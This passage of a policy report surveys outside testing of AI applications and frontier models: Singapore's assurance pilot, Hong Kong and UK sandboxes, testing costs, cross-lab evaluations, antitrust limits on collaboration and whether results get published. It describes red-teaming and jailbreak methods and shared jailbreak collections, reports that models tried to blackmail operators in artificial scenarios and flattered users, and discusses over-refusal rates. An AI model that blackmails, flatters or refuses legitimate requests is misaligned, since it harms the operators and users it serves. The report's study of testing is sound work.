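SoftServe had broken a free-text summary down into items that a simple program could mark, so it didn't need an AI judge. The two teams spent about 30 hours on the work, and running the model cost very little.

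The scores are confidential, but SoftServe reported that the recommendation was sometimes correct even when a fact was wrong. Several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so one mistake doesn't always change it. A tester who looked only at the final advice would have passed these summaries, although the same mistake could change the advice for another patient. The test also showed that SoftServe's own testing program didn't cover some unusual cases.

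SoftServe considered 100 documents too few to capture how much such reports vary, and mentioned 1,000 as the number needed to predict accuracy in practice. If the application had given the right recommendation in 95 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be about 89% to 98%. With 950 of 1,000, it would narrow to about 93% to 96%. If a doctor reads the summary, a hospital might accept an application that is wrong in 4% of cases, but probably not one that is wrong in 11%.

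The only change the case study records is the new prompt format. It also makes three suggestions: attaching the source sentence to each fact so that a doctor can check it at a glance, including examples of medical abbreviations in the prompt, and sending cases to a person when the application has low confidence in a fact. The Foundation doesn't report whether the hospital adopted them.

### A chatbot for airport passengers

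Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers questions from the public, so the airport had to expect both confused travellers and people trying to make it say something offensive. The airport and its testers decided what to test for based on what mattered to the business and its passengers, rather than working through a list of regulations. They chose hallucination, toxic content and over-refusal, which means refusing to answer questions that the chatbot should answer.

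Guardrails AI tested how the chatbot handles unusual but honest requests. It worked with the airport's business staff to draw up user personas, then used human ideas and a language model to produce many prompts that such users might write. A second firm, PRISM Eval, used an automated tool to make thousands of attempts, in multi-turn conversations, to draw out harmful answers in six areas of content safety.

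The testers measured over-refusal as the percentage of AskMax's refused requests that were within its mandate and answerable from its documents. This measure is sensible but easy to misread. If a chatbot refuses 200 requests and 30 of them were legitimate, its false refusal rate is 15%. But if it received 5,000 legitimate requests in total, it refused only 0.6% of them. An engineer tuning the filter would want the first figure, while a manager who wants to know how many passengers leave without help needs the second.

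Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. In an essay in the Foundation's report on the pilot, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, estimates that testers need about 10,000 prompts per type of risk to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. This estimate is too low, because 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of seeing the failure at least once. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. The correction strengthens his conclusion that testers can't rely on brute force and should aim at situations where failures are likely. The results of such targeted tests, like those from the DEF CON event, don't show how often ordinary users would see a failure.

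The Foundation's report gives no failure rates for AskMax and describes no changes to it. Another airport could copy the method but couldn't tell from the report how much the method had improved the chatbot.

### What the 17 pairs learned about testing

The most common difficulty was getting suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 pairs mentioned. Historical records needed new labels or had to be anonymised, and some applications were too new to have any. Only five pairs used standard benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as toxic content. The others wrote or generated their own test cases. Resaro, which tested an anti-money-laundering assistant made by Tookitaki, took 100 ordinary queries and altered them by removing values or adding numerical and logical errors. This is an easy way to enlarge a small dataset, but it reveals only the kinds of problems the tester thought of.

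Most pairs used a few hundred test cases. Many spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, including the deployer's time, and a few spent hundreds of hours. Much of this time went into deciding what to test, which left little for running the tests.

The Foundation found that testing required subject experts at every stage, and that deployers underestimated how much of the experts' time it would take. It gives an example of why engineers can't simply pick a score from a software library. Two measures may both be called "faithfulness", but one tests whether the source supports an answer, and the other only whether the source contradicts it. If a chatbot states that a lounge closes at nine and the documents don't mention closing times, the answer fails the first test and passes the second. Someone who knows the business has to decide which measure is appropriate. An expert also knows which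 errors make an output useless, such as the wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy summary that can otherwise contain nearly every important point.

About as many pairs used AI judges as used human reviewers. (The Foundation's text gives 14 for AI and 13 for people, and its table gives the reverse.) Most used both and had people mark a sample to check the AI judge, which the Network's multilingual tests had shown to be necessary. Where a simple program can check the output, as in the hospital's case, using one is probably better still.

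Several pairs also learned more from the test by examining intermediate steps. Advai, a British testing firm, refined its attacks on Checkmate's agent because it knew how each step passed its work to the next. The same knowledge helps the deployer find the cause of a failure. Only three of the 17 applications used agents, so the pilot offers limited guidance on them. Singapore has since studied agents in a separate trial with Google. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026) reports that the trial found strong potential for automation but risks in oversight, cybersecurity and privacy.

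### Volunteers, scope and the missing comparison

The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can test a real application in a few weeks at moderate cost, and that they run into similar obstacles in banks, hospitals and airports. It is much weaker evidence about how reliable such applications are. The scores are secret, and the participants are volunteers, as with NIST's leaderboard. Even if the scores were published, readers could infer little about the average chatbot from a low failure rate among volunteers.

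Deployers also decided which risks to test. They know their applications best, so this is a reasonable start, but they can leave out a risk because it is expensive to measure or embarrassing. The Foundation's chart shows that deployers gave some risks high priority and then didn't test them during the pilot. A simple improvement would be to let the tester add one risk of its choice. The case study could also list the risks that the deployer and tester considered but left out.

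The pilot had no comparison group, so it is also unknown whether testing improved the applications. Software teams routinely fix faults without outside help. IMDA could find out by accepting, say, 40 applications at once and randomly choosing 20 to test first. After three months, before testing began on the other 20, a separate team would run the same short test on all 40. The result would be rough because the applications differ so much, but a large effect should be visible, and every participant would still get tested.

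The pilot also does not show whether a different tester would have reached the same conclusions. Two applications had two testers each, but at the airport the firms divided the work instead of repeating each other's tests. Participants asked for standards that would give two testers the same result for the same system. In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit testing firms. This should help deployers avoid incompetent testers, but competent teams can still disagree, as the US and Singapore institutes did over school mathematics.

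### Financial regulators in Hong Kong and the UK

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, provides a test environment, whereas participants in Singapore arrange their own. It opened its GenA.I. Sandbox in August 2024 with the technology hub Cyberport. In March 2026, HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) extended the sandbox to securities firms, insurers and pension providers under the name GenA.I. Sandbox++. Participants use Cyberport's graphics processors free of charge and receive comments from their regulators, but pay for their own staff and technology partners.

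The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gets involved later, when a firm is ready to use its application. Its AI Live Testing programme takes place in a controlled live market with real customers, according to Retail Banker International (2026). Firms that are still experimenting can use the FCA's separate Supercharged Sandbox. The table compares the two regulators' programmes with Singapore's.

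| | Singapore: Assurance Sandbox | Hong Kong: GenA.I. Sandbox++ | UK: AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An outside firm | The institution, usually with a technology partner | The firm, with help from the FCA and Advai |
| Main support | Introductions and a testing guide | Free computing, technical help and supervisors' comments | Tailored advice on risk and monitoring |
| Length | Up to three months | Six to eight months | From April to the end of 2026 for the second cohort |
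| Regulator's role | Optional observer | Selects projects and receives a final report | Selects firms and works with them |
| Published results | Case studies without scores | Report on the first cohort, with some figures | Evaluation report due in early 2027 |

Hong Kong's regulators favour innovative and complex proposals over common ones, so their results describe ambitious projects rather than typical bank chatbots. The HKMA chose 15 use cases from more than 40 proposals for the first cohort, and 27 from more than 60 for the second. HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* announced another 36 in August 2026, chosen from nearly 100 and involving 30 financial institutions. These focus on agents that handle tasks such as payments and insurance claims, and on using one AI system to supervise another. The trials were due to start later that year.

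The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) contains more numbers than Singapore's case studies. Banks reported preparing suspicious transaction reports, which they must file when they suspect money laundering, in 30% to 80% less time. Processing a memo took five minutes instead of a day, and users rated 86% of outputs favourably. The banks measured all this themselves, and the HKMA doesn't give the number of users or the time they spent correcting mistakes. Users may also have rated incorrect outputs favourably.

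In one of the HKMA's examples, a bank wanted Qwen3-32B to draft suspicious transaction reports. With better prompts alone, the drafts scored below 0.02 on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the wording matches an expert's report. After the bank trained the model on 1,000 sample narratives, the drafts scored above 0.86. The HKMA calls this excellent performance, but the scores show only that the model learned to write in the right form. A draft that says a customer sent HK$500,000 when the customer received it differs from the correct report by a single word, so it would still get a high score. Scores above 0.86 are also unusually high for free text. The reports may follow a fixed template, or the test reports may have closely resembled those used in training. The bank could find out whether the drafts are accurate by checking names, amounts and dates one by one,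 as SoftServe did with the polyps.

Another bank's test for bias is easier to recommend because it used a controlled comparison, which most application tests lack. The bank asked its chatbot pairs of questions that were identical except for one attribute, such as the customer's age or gender. It replaced any mention of the attribute in the answers with a placeholder, then compared their wording, meaning and tone. Because only the attribute differs within each pair, a consistent difference in the answers is hard to explain by anything else.

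The three programmes also differ in how much the regulator learns. In Hong Kong, each institution must send its supervisor a final report, so officials hear about problems that a Singaporean company could keep to itself. This requirement may also make a bank less frank. Respondents to the FCA's consultation wanted live testing kept separate from supervision.

The FCA's first cohort included Monzo, NatWest and Santander. The second, which began testing in April 2026, has eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS (FCA, 2026). Their applications include investment support, credit score insights and payments made by AI agents. Testing with real customers is more realistic than a simulation, but a mistake can cost somebody money, so firms need to be able to stop a trial quickly.

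Respondents had asked the FCA whether 90% accuracy is enough or whether an application needs 95%, and whether it must match human staff or beat them. Live testing could help answer these questions if firms also record how often their staff make the same mistakes on similar cases. An application that is right 93% of the time would be an improvement if staff are right 90% of the time, but worse if they are right 97% of the time.

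## Costs, competition and commercial interests

Banks in Hong Kong's sandbox test on processors provided free of charge, while companies in Singapore's programme negotiate a price with their tester. These arrangements matter because whoever pays for a test usually has some say in what it measures. For unreleased models, however, the largest cost is the revenue the developer loses while testing delays their release, which is usually not included in the testing budget.

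### What a test costs

Evaluators rarely publish the price of a single test. Running the model can be cheap. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 per run. Long hacking tasks cost more to run, but staff are often the larger expense. If the 3,000 attempts in the 30-day plan described earlier cost $20 each, and six testers cost $25,000 each for the month, their institute would pay $60,000 for computing and $150,000 for staff, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

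CAISI's budget gives a rough upper limit on its cost per evaluation. At $10 million a year, it would have received about $17.5 million between its first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026, by which time it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Even if all of that money had gone to evaluations, each would have cost at most about $440,000. This figure leaves out experts on loan from other agencies and anything the developers provided free.

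### Who pays, and what they pay for

| Source of money | Example | Likely effect on the choice of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Public budget | CAISI: $10 million a year; AISI: about eight times as much; Canada's institute: C$50 million over five years | Favours national security and other government priorities |
| Company fees | Deployers in Singapore pay their testers a negotiated price | The client can leave out expensive or embarrassing risks |
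| Donated model use and computing | METR and Transluce use developers' models without charge | The developer's usage limits can decide how large a test is |
| Membership dues | MLCommons funds its benchmarks largely this way | Favours subjects on which the members agree |
| Philanthropy | METR: commitments of about $71 million in six months | Favours the risks that worry donors, often catastrophic ones |

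None of these funding sources is neutral, but company fees probably create the most direct conflict, because a testing firm that reports bad results may lose its next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the US government's classified cyber benchmark. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on money from the Defense Department rather than from developers, and they might be slow to criticise a test that the department likes.

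Combining funding from several sources helps a little. The AI Safety Fund, which four developers and several philanthropists started in 2023 with more than $10 million, pays for independent research. But a fund of that size could cover CAISI's costs for only a year.

A compulsory levy would raise more money and prevent developers from choosing their tester. American drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration a fee of more than $4 million for a typical new drug application, and in return the agency aims to finish its reviews by set dates. A similar arrangement would appeal to AI developers, but it could push testers to finish on time when they should keep testing.

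### The price of delay

If a new model would earn its developer an extra $5 million a day until a successor replaces it on a fixed date, a 30-day delay would cost $150 million, about 700 times as much as the $210,000 test above. The loss would be smaller if customers bought later or if the developer needed 20 of those days for its own preparations anyway, and larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

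On these numbers, underfunding an institute costs more than it saves. If extra staff shortened the review by one day, the developer would gain $5 million, although adding people can't speed up every step.

Testers can do much of their work before the launch by starting on prototypes, but they still have to check the final version. A limited release lets the developer earn some revenue while testing continues. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A limited release works less well for a consumer product, and it gives the chosen partners a head start on their competitors.

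An equal waiting period for all developers would remove most of the competitive harm. Several companies might be willing to give the government more than 30 days if their rivals did too. But agreeing on this among themselves may break competition law.

### Trade secrets and bad results

Confidentiality clauses and secure enclaves reduce the risk that a test exposes trade secrets, but developers still worry about mandatory schemes. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice said that the auditing and data-sharing rules in a bipartisan bill could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that helps the public understand risks (Toner, 2026). Both concerns are reasonable.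 A developer could list what it withholds and give a reason for each item, but outsiders would still find it hard to tell whether the information is a real trade secret or just embarrassing.

Competitors can use a bad result in their sales pitches even if the test was fair. If one supplier to banks submits its model and another doesn't, the one that submitted may be the only one with a published failure. The partners can give developers time to fix a flaw before disclosing it, test several models at once, and forbid the use of scores in advertising. Competitors could still show customers the public report. Withholding the scores would prevent this, but it would also prevent customers from using them to choose a safer model.

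### Free riding

Developers can also benefit from a shared test without helping to pay for it. Suppose a secret set of biology questions costs $3 million and is worth $1 million to each of six developers. No developer would build it alone, but if they split the cost equally, each pays $500,000 and has a net gain of $500,000. A developer that refuses to pay but still uses the test gains the full $1 million. If three refuse, the other three must pay $1 million each, which is as much as the test is worth to them.

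The usual remedy for free-riding is to let only contributors use the test. This works for tools that help engineers but works badly for safety tests, because a developer that won't pay may have the model that most needs testing. Letting firms contribute questions or staff instead of money makes it easier for small firms to join.

Public money avoids the problem. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance among priorities in AI security. The case for public funding is strongest for measures that no single company can justify commercially. Taxpayers may fairly ask why they should subsidise some of the world's richest companies, which is another argument for a levy.

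### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models at low cost by running their own internal safety evaluations on them. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so that filters wouldn't interrupt the tests, and both published their findings in August.

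In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. They were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made more mistakes. Which is better depends on the use. A hospital would probably prefer the refusals, but someone writing a quiz might not.

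Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. All the models sometimes tried to blackmail their operator in artificial scenarios, and all except o3 tended to flatter users to some degree.

Each company thus published results that made some of its own models look worse than a competitor's. This was probably easier because both companies were exposed at once. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, since each company had developed its tests on its own models and knew best how to run them.

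Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the exercise covered only public models, so the findings came too late to influence a release. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time they appeared. The companies also had no secret intelligence about attackers, no neutral evaluator to run one test on all the models, and no outsider to check what they left out. They had no duty to repeat the exercise. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, although it said it would keep access open for safety testing.

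### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum offers a more permanent arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information. Its scope took about a year to define, with help from the members' lawyers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

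- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data;
- threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have since shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update*. This should save effort, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. But the Forum doesn't say how many reports members shared or how many fixes followed, and Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works.

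In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three rivals were using the Forum to detect distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. But Just Security quotes the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, as saying that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

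The Forum also has few members, and they don't include SpaceXAI or any startups. Governments receive information only when a developer chooses to brief them. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes these briefings as potentially informal and ongoing, and they can include early red-teaming results. An institute that needs complete information can't rely on them.

### What competition law allows rivals to share

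Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves (*per se*), usually without considering the parties' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses.

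Applied to AI developers, Felstead's analysis suggests the following risks.

| What rivals share or agree | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, including a minimum price for safer models | Very high | A wish to fund safety work doesn't excuse price fixing |
| Which company serves businesses and which serves consumers | Very high | This divides the market |
| A joint decision to pause or hold back a model | High | A court may see it as a restriction of output |
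| Release dates, product plans and customer data | High | These help rivals coordinate even without an agreement |
| Access to unreleased models | Moderate | It helps testers but can reveal product plans |
| Incident reports, test methods and safety findings | Lower | They can improve products without limiting competition |

Good intentions offer companies limited protection under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public. It held, in effect, that a group can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who agree to delay a model because they think competing to release it is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

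On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of their products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days after that, Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk and went ahead.

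The allegations in the case are unproven and concern slowing down, not testing, but the case may still make company lawyers more nervous about any meeting between rivals. Partners in a joint test can reduce the legal risk by keeping a written agenda, sending technical staff instead of sales managers, and giving release dates only to the evaluator.

### A government or auditor in the middle

Bilateral testing avoids much of the problem. When CAISI tests models from five developers under five separate agreements, no developer has to promise a competitor anything. Each can decide for itself whether to delay its model after seeing the results.

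Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how antitrust risk depends on the way developers arrange to pause after a model fails a dangerous-capability test. If each developer decides alone, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A contract to pause together is very risky. Developers could instead each hire the same independent auditor and promise to stop whenever any developer's model fails. One company's failure would still hold back another's product, but objective criteria and an independent auditor would strengthen the argument for applying the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, developers don't violate antitrust law by obeying it.

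Official encouragement protects companies from antitrust liability much less than a legal requirement does. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from officials gave the companies no immunity. If the White House asked all developers to wait 30 days and they then agreed among themselves to comply, the request would therefore not necessarily protect them.

An intermediary can also cause harm by passing sensitive information between competitors. The US Justice Department accused Agri Stats, an information exchange for meat producers, of distributing sensitive data that helped producers raise prices and cut output. The case ended in a settlement, and American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* cites the case as a reason for clearer guidance. An institute should tell all developers about a new jailbreak, but it should not tell them that a competitor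 has postponed its launch to October.

### Clearance and exemptions in the United States

Developers already have a few ways to reduce their antitrust risk. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research, and partners who notify the government can limit damages to actual losses. The Act probably covers jointly designed red-teaming, but it excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products. Its protection applies to formal contracts, so it doesn't suit an engineer who wants to call a competitor about an urgent flaw. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a planned project, but getting an answer often takes months.

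The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They have since asked for comments on a replacement, and CEI, a free-market think tank, urged them to include a safe harbour for AI safety work. Such guidance would help, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs.

Congress solved a similar problem in 2015 by exempting the exchange of cyber-threat information from antitrust law. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed to do the same for AI. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would work as follows:

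1. It covers six risks, including theft by hostile states, weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI.
2. Companies may exchange information and assistance to test for or reduce these risks. They may not use this to fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts.
3. They may also agree to delay or limit a model if they first notify the Justice Department in writing. They don't need its approval.
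4. In court, a company has to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for security. Other purposes may play no more than an "insubstantial part".
5. The Attorney General can still ask a court to stop conduct that would probably increase the risks overall.

A joint test of whether AI models give help with pathogens would clearly fit, but a test of whether chatbots give bad medical advice or discriminate against job applicants probably wouldn't. For the second kind, developers would have to rely on existing law.

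An article in Just Security argues that the exemption is urgently needed, though its writers contributed to the bill. Others suspect the companies' motives. The Trump administration called their request for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. However, they were asked about slowing or coordinating releases, which is much harder to defend than joint testing.

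Congress would do better to separate an antitrust exemption for sharing tests and safety findings from one that lets rivals hold back products together. The first would help evaluators and pose little danger to customers. The second could protect the public from a dangerous model, but it could also protect the leading developers from competition. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. No exemption was law when the consumers sued in September.

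### European rules

EU law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but it allows them if they promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts much joint research. It covers competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25%, which the leading AI developers might well exceed. They would then have to check whether their project meets the four conditions above. The exemption doesn't cover agreements to fix prices or limit output.

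In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the cartel, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. But the Commission told the companies that it did not object to their work on common quality standards for the cleaning fluid or on joint software for dosing it. By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably build a shared test for dangerous biological knowledge, but they couldn't legally agree not to make their safeguards better than the test requires.

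## Publishing the results and judging their independence

Competition law allows rivals to build a shared test, but it doesn't determine who should see the results. A minister can question the testers in private, but a hospital that wants to buy the model or a researcher who doubts the findings can see only what the partners publish.

### What an outsider needs to know

Suppose an institute and a developer announce that a new model completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks and that they consider the risk low. A reader can't tell whether the conclusion follows from the score.

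The reader needs to know exactly which version of the model was tested and what access the testers had. If the developer retrained the model after the test, the score may describe a model that no customer will use. If the testers used the public version and it refused 40 of 100 tasks and completed 12, it succeeded on 20% of the 60 tasks it attempted, and how it would have done on the other 40 is unknown.

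Testing time and elicitation matter just as much. A low score after three days of testing with one attempt per task is weak evidence that the risk is low, while the same score after four weeks and ten attempts per task would be fairly reassuring. The score can also understate the risk if the marking program counted only complete break-ins. If the model got stuck at the last step in 25 other tasks, a skilled attacker could probably finish many of those by hand.

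For 12 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 20%. Evaluators should say whether the interval describes how much the score would vary on the same tasks or on new tasks of the same kind. The second kind of interval is usually wider and more useful. A publication listed by NIST argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results, which would make clear what an interval covers. No interval accounts for refusals or hurried testing, so a score that looks precise can still be badly wrong.

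Last, the partners should state who could change the text, what they removed, and whether the conclusions depend on the removed material. One sentence is often enough, such as "The developer read the draft and removed two passages about its filters, but could not alter the conclusions."

None of this is standard practice yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

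### When secrecy is justified

A report could do real harm if it included a working jailbreak or identified the stage of making a pathogen at which the model helped most. Protecting trade secrets can also be a fair reason to leave something out. But readers can't tell from a redaction alone whether it hides dangerous information or an embarrassing result.

When a published report omits a passage, readers and partners can ask whether anyone could use it to cause harm or copy the product, and whether the partners would have withheld it if the result had been flattering. A developer that announces "no universal jailbreak found" one year and calls the number of jailbreaks too sensitive the next is probably protecting its reputation. Developers eventually fix many flaws and then have much less reason to hide them, so the partners can set a date for publishing the withheld details.

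Publishing a bare score for an American model seems no more dangerous than what CAISI and AISI have already published about a Chinese one. In July 2026 they announced that the safeguards of Kimi K3 had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the date by which the developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download the weights. Officials might argue that even a bare score tells attackers which model to use, but that risk also applied to Kimi K3, which nobody would be able to recall after its release. An American developer can at least patch the flaw and close the attackers' accounts.

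A better argument for secrecy is that foreign governments could learn from detailed results what US agencies can do with the most capable models, which are American. This may justify classifying the NSA's cyber benchmark, but hardly every result.

Secrecy can also keep findings from the people who could act on them. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the June executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the agency's assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so moving work from CAISI to the NSA probably moves it out of public view.

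### Results that stayed unpublished

In October 2024, NIST held a red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Over two days, a few dozen researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems, including Meta's Llama, misbehave, for example by leaking personal data. They also found that some categories in NIST's risk framework were too vague to use. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had not published the results. Wired's anonymous sources said the report on the exercise was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

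This reason is unrelated to hazards. NIST could have left out the wording of the attacks, and the criticism of its framework endangered nobody. If the sources are right, the agency kept quiet without being ordered to. Such self-censorship is harder to detect than an order because it leaves no instruction for a journalist or a court to find.

The better-known case began with a story by Amrith Ramkumar in the Wall Street Journal on 9 June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. They said officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the June executive order into effect. The sources described concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons,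 and said CAISI would continue testing and working with other agencies. Letters from two members of Congress, Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) and Khanna (2026), cite the Journal's story, so they don't independently confirm it.

A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the order, replying that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". On 30 June Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

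The centre has continued to publish some work since the order, although the Associated Press still reported in November that it "has stopped publishing its research", according to ABC News. NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes assessments of three Chinese models released after the order: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It also includes draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Either the order never covered Chinese models, or officials relaxed it within weeks.

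The list has no comparable report on a new American model, but it had few before June either. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, yet the only entry that announces a pre-deployment test dates from when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Outsiders were already missing most of the results, so the order may have stopped less than the headlines suggested.

CAISI seems to have stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna, a Democrat, complained about this in August, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish such results "as appropriate". It is hard to think of a security reason for withholding them, since knowing that a chatbot avoids certain subjects doesn't help an attacker. CAISI may have lacked staff or had other priorities, but it could have given that explanation publicly.

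The Trump administration also declined to release key documents about its August testing framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Fixes and release decisions

Joint tests have led to fixes. OpenAI repaired its agent within a business day in 2025, and Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak. Tests that changed whether or when a developer released a model are much harder to find.

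The closest candidates for releases influenced by government testing are Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6, which both had limited releases, the latter at the government's request. Public accounts don't establish whether government test results contributed to these decisions, and a developer's own tests or a general fear of hacking could have led to the same ones. Kimi K3 is a clearer case of governments not influencing a release, since its weights were released despite a public warning from two governments. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the American system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes.

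Judging the tests by whether they delay a launch may be slightly unfair. If testers find a flaw in a prototype and the developer fixes it, there is no reason to delay the launch, so the most useful tests may never affect a release date. A developer may also be more careful because it knows that outsiders will look. But there is no public record of either a test that worked early or one that came too late to matter, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

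With little extra work, the partners could make it easier to tell whether a test affected the release of a model. Before the test, the developer would write down which results would make it delay or restrict the model. Afterwards, the report would state when the findings arrived, when the release decision was made and what the developer changed. If an institute did this for 20 tests and found that the findings arrived after the decision in 12 of them, it would know that it needed earlier access more than better measurements.

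### The minimum conditions of AEF-1

Even a complete report is hard to trust if the evaluator couldn't have written anything else. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 for judging whether an outside evaluation had the conditions it needed. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the minimum conditions concern:

- **Access.** Testers can at least put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally examine its internals.
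- **Resources.** They have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Analytic autonomy.** They decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- **Transparency.** They explain their methods.

METR's work at Anthropic shows why it helps to grade access, autonomy and transparency separately instead of giving a single grade for "independence". METR did well on access and fairly well on autonomy, but Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from following how METR reached its conclusions.

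AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. An AISI test in August 2026 could have met every condition even if the next one didn't take place in September, when developers withheld their models for 17 days. The standard also covers only evaluators that already have a model to test, so it can't be used to identify those that never get access.

### Who designs a test and who can run it

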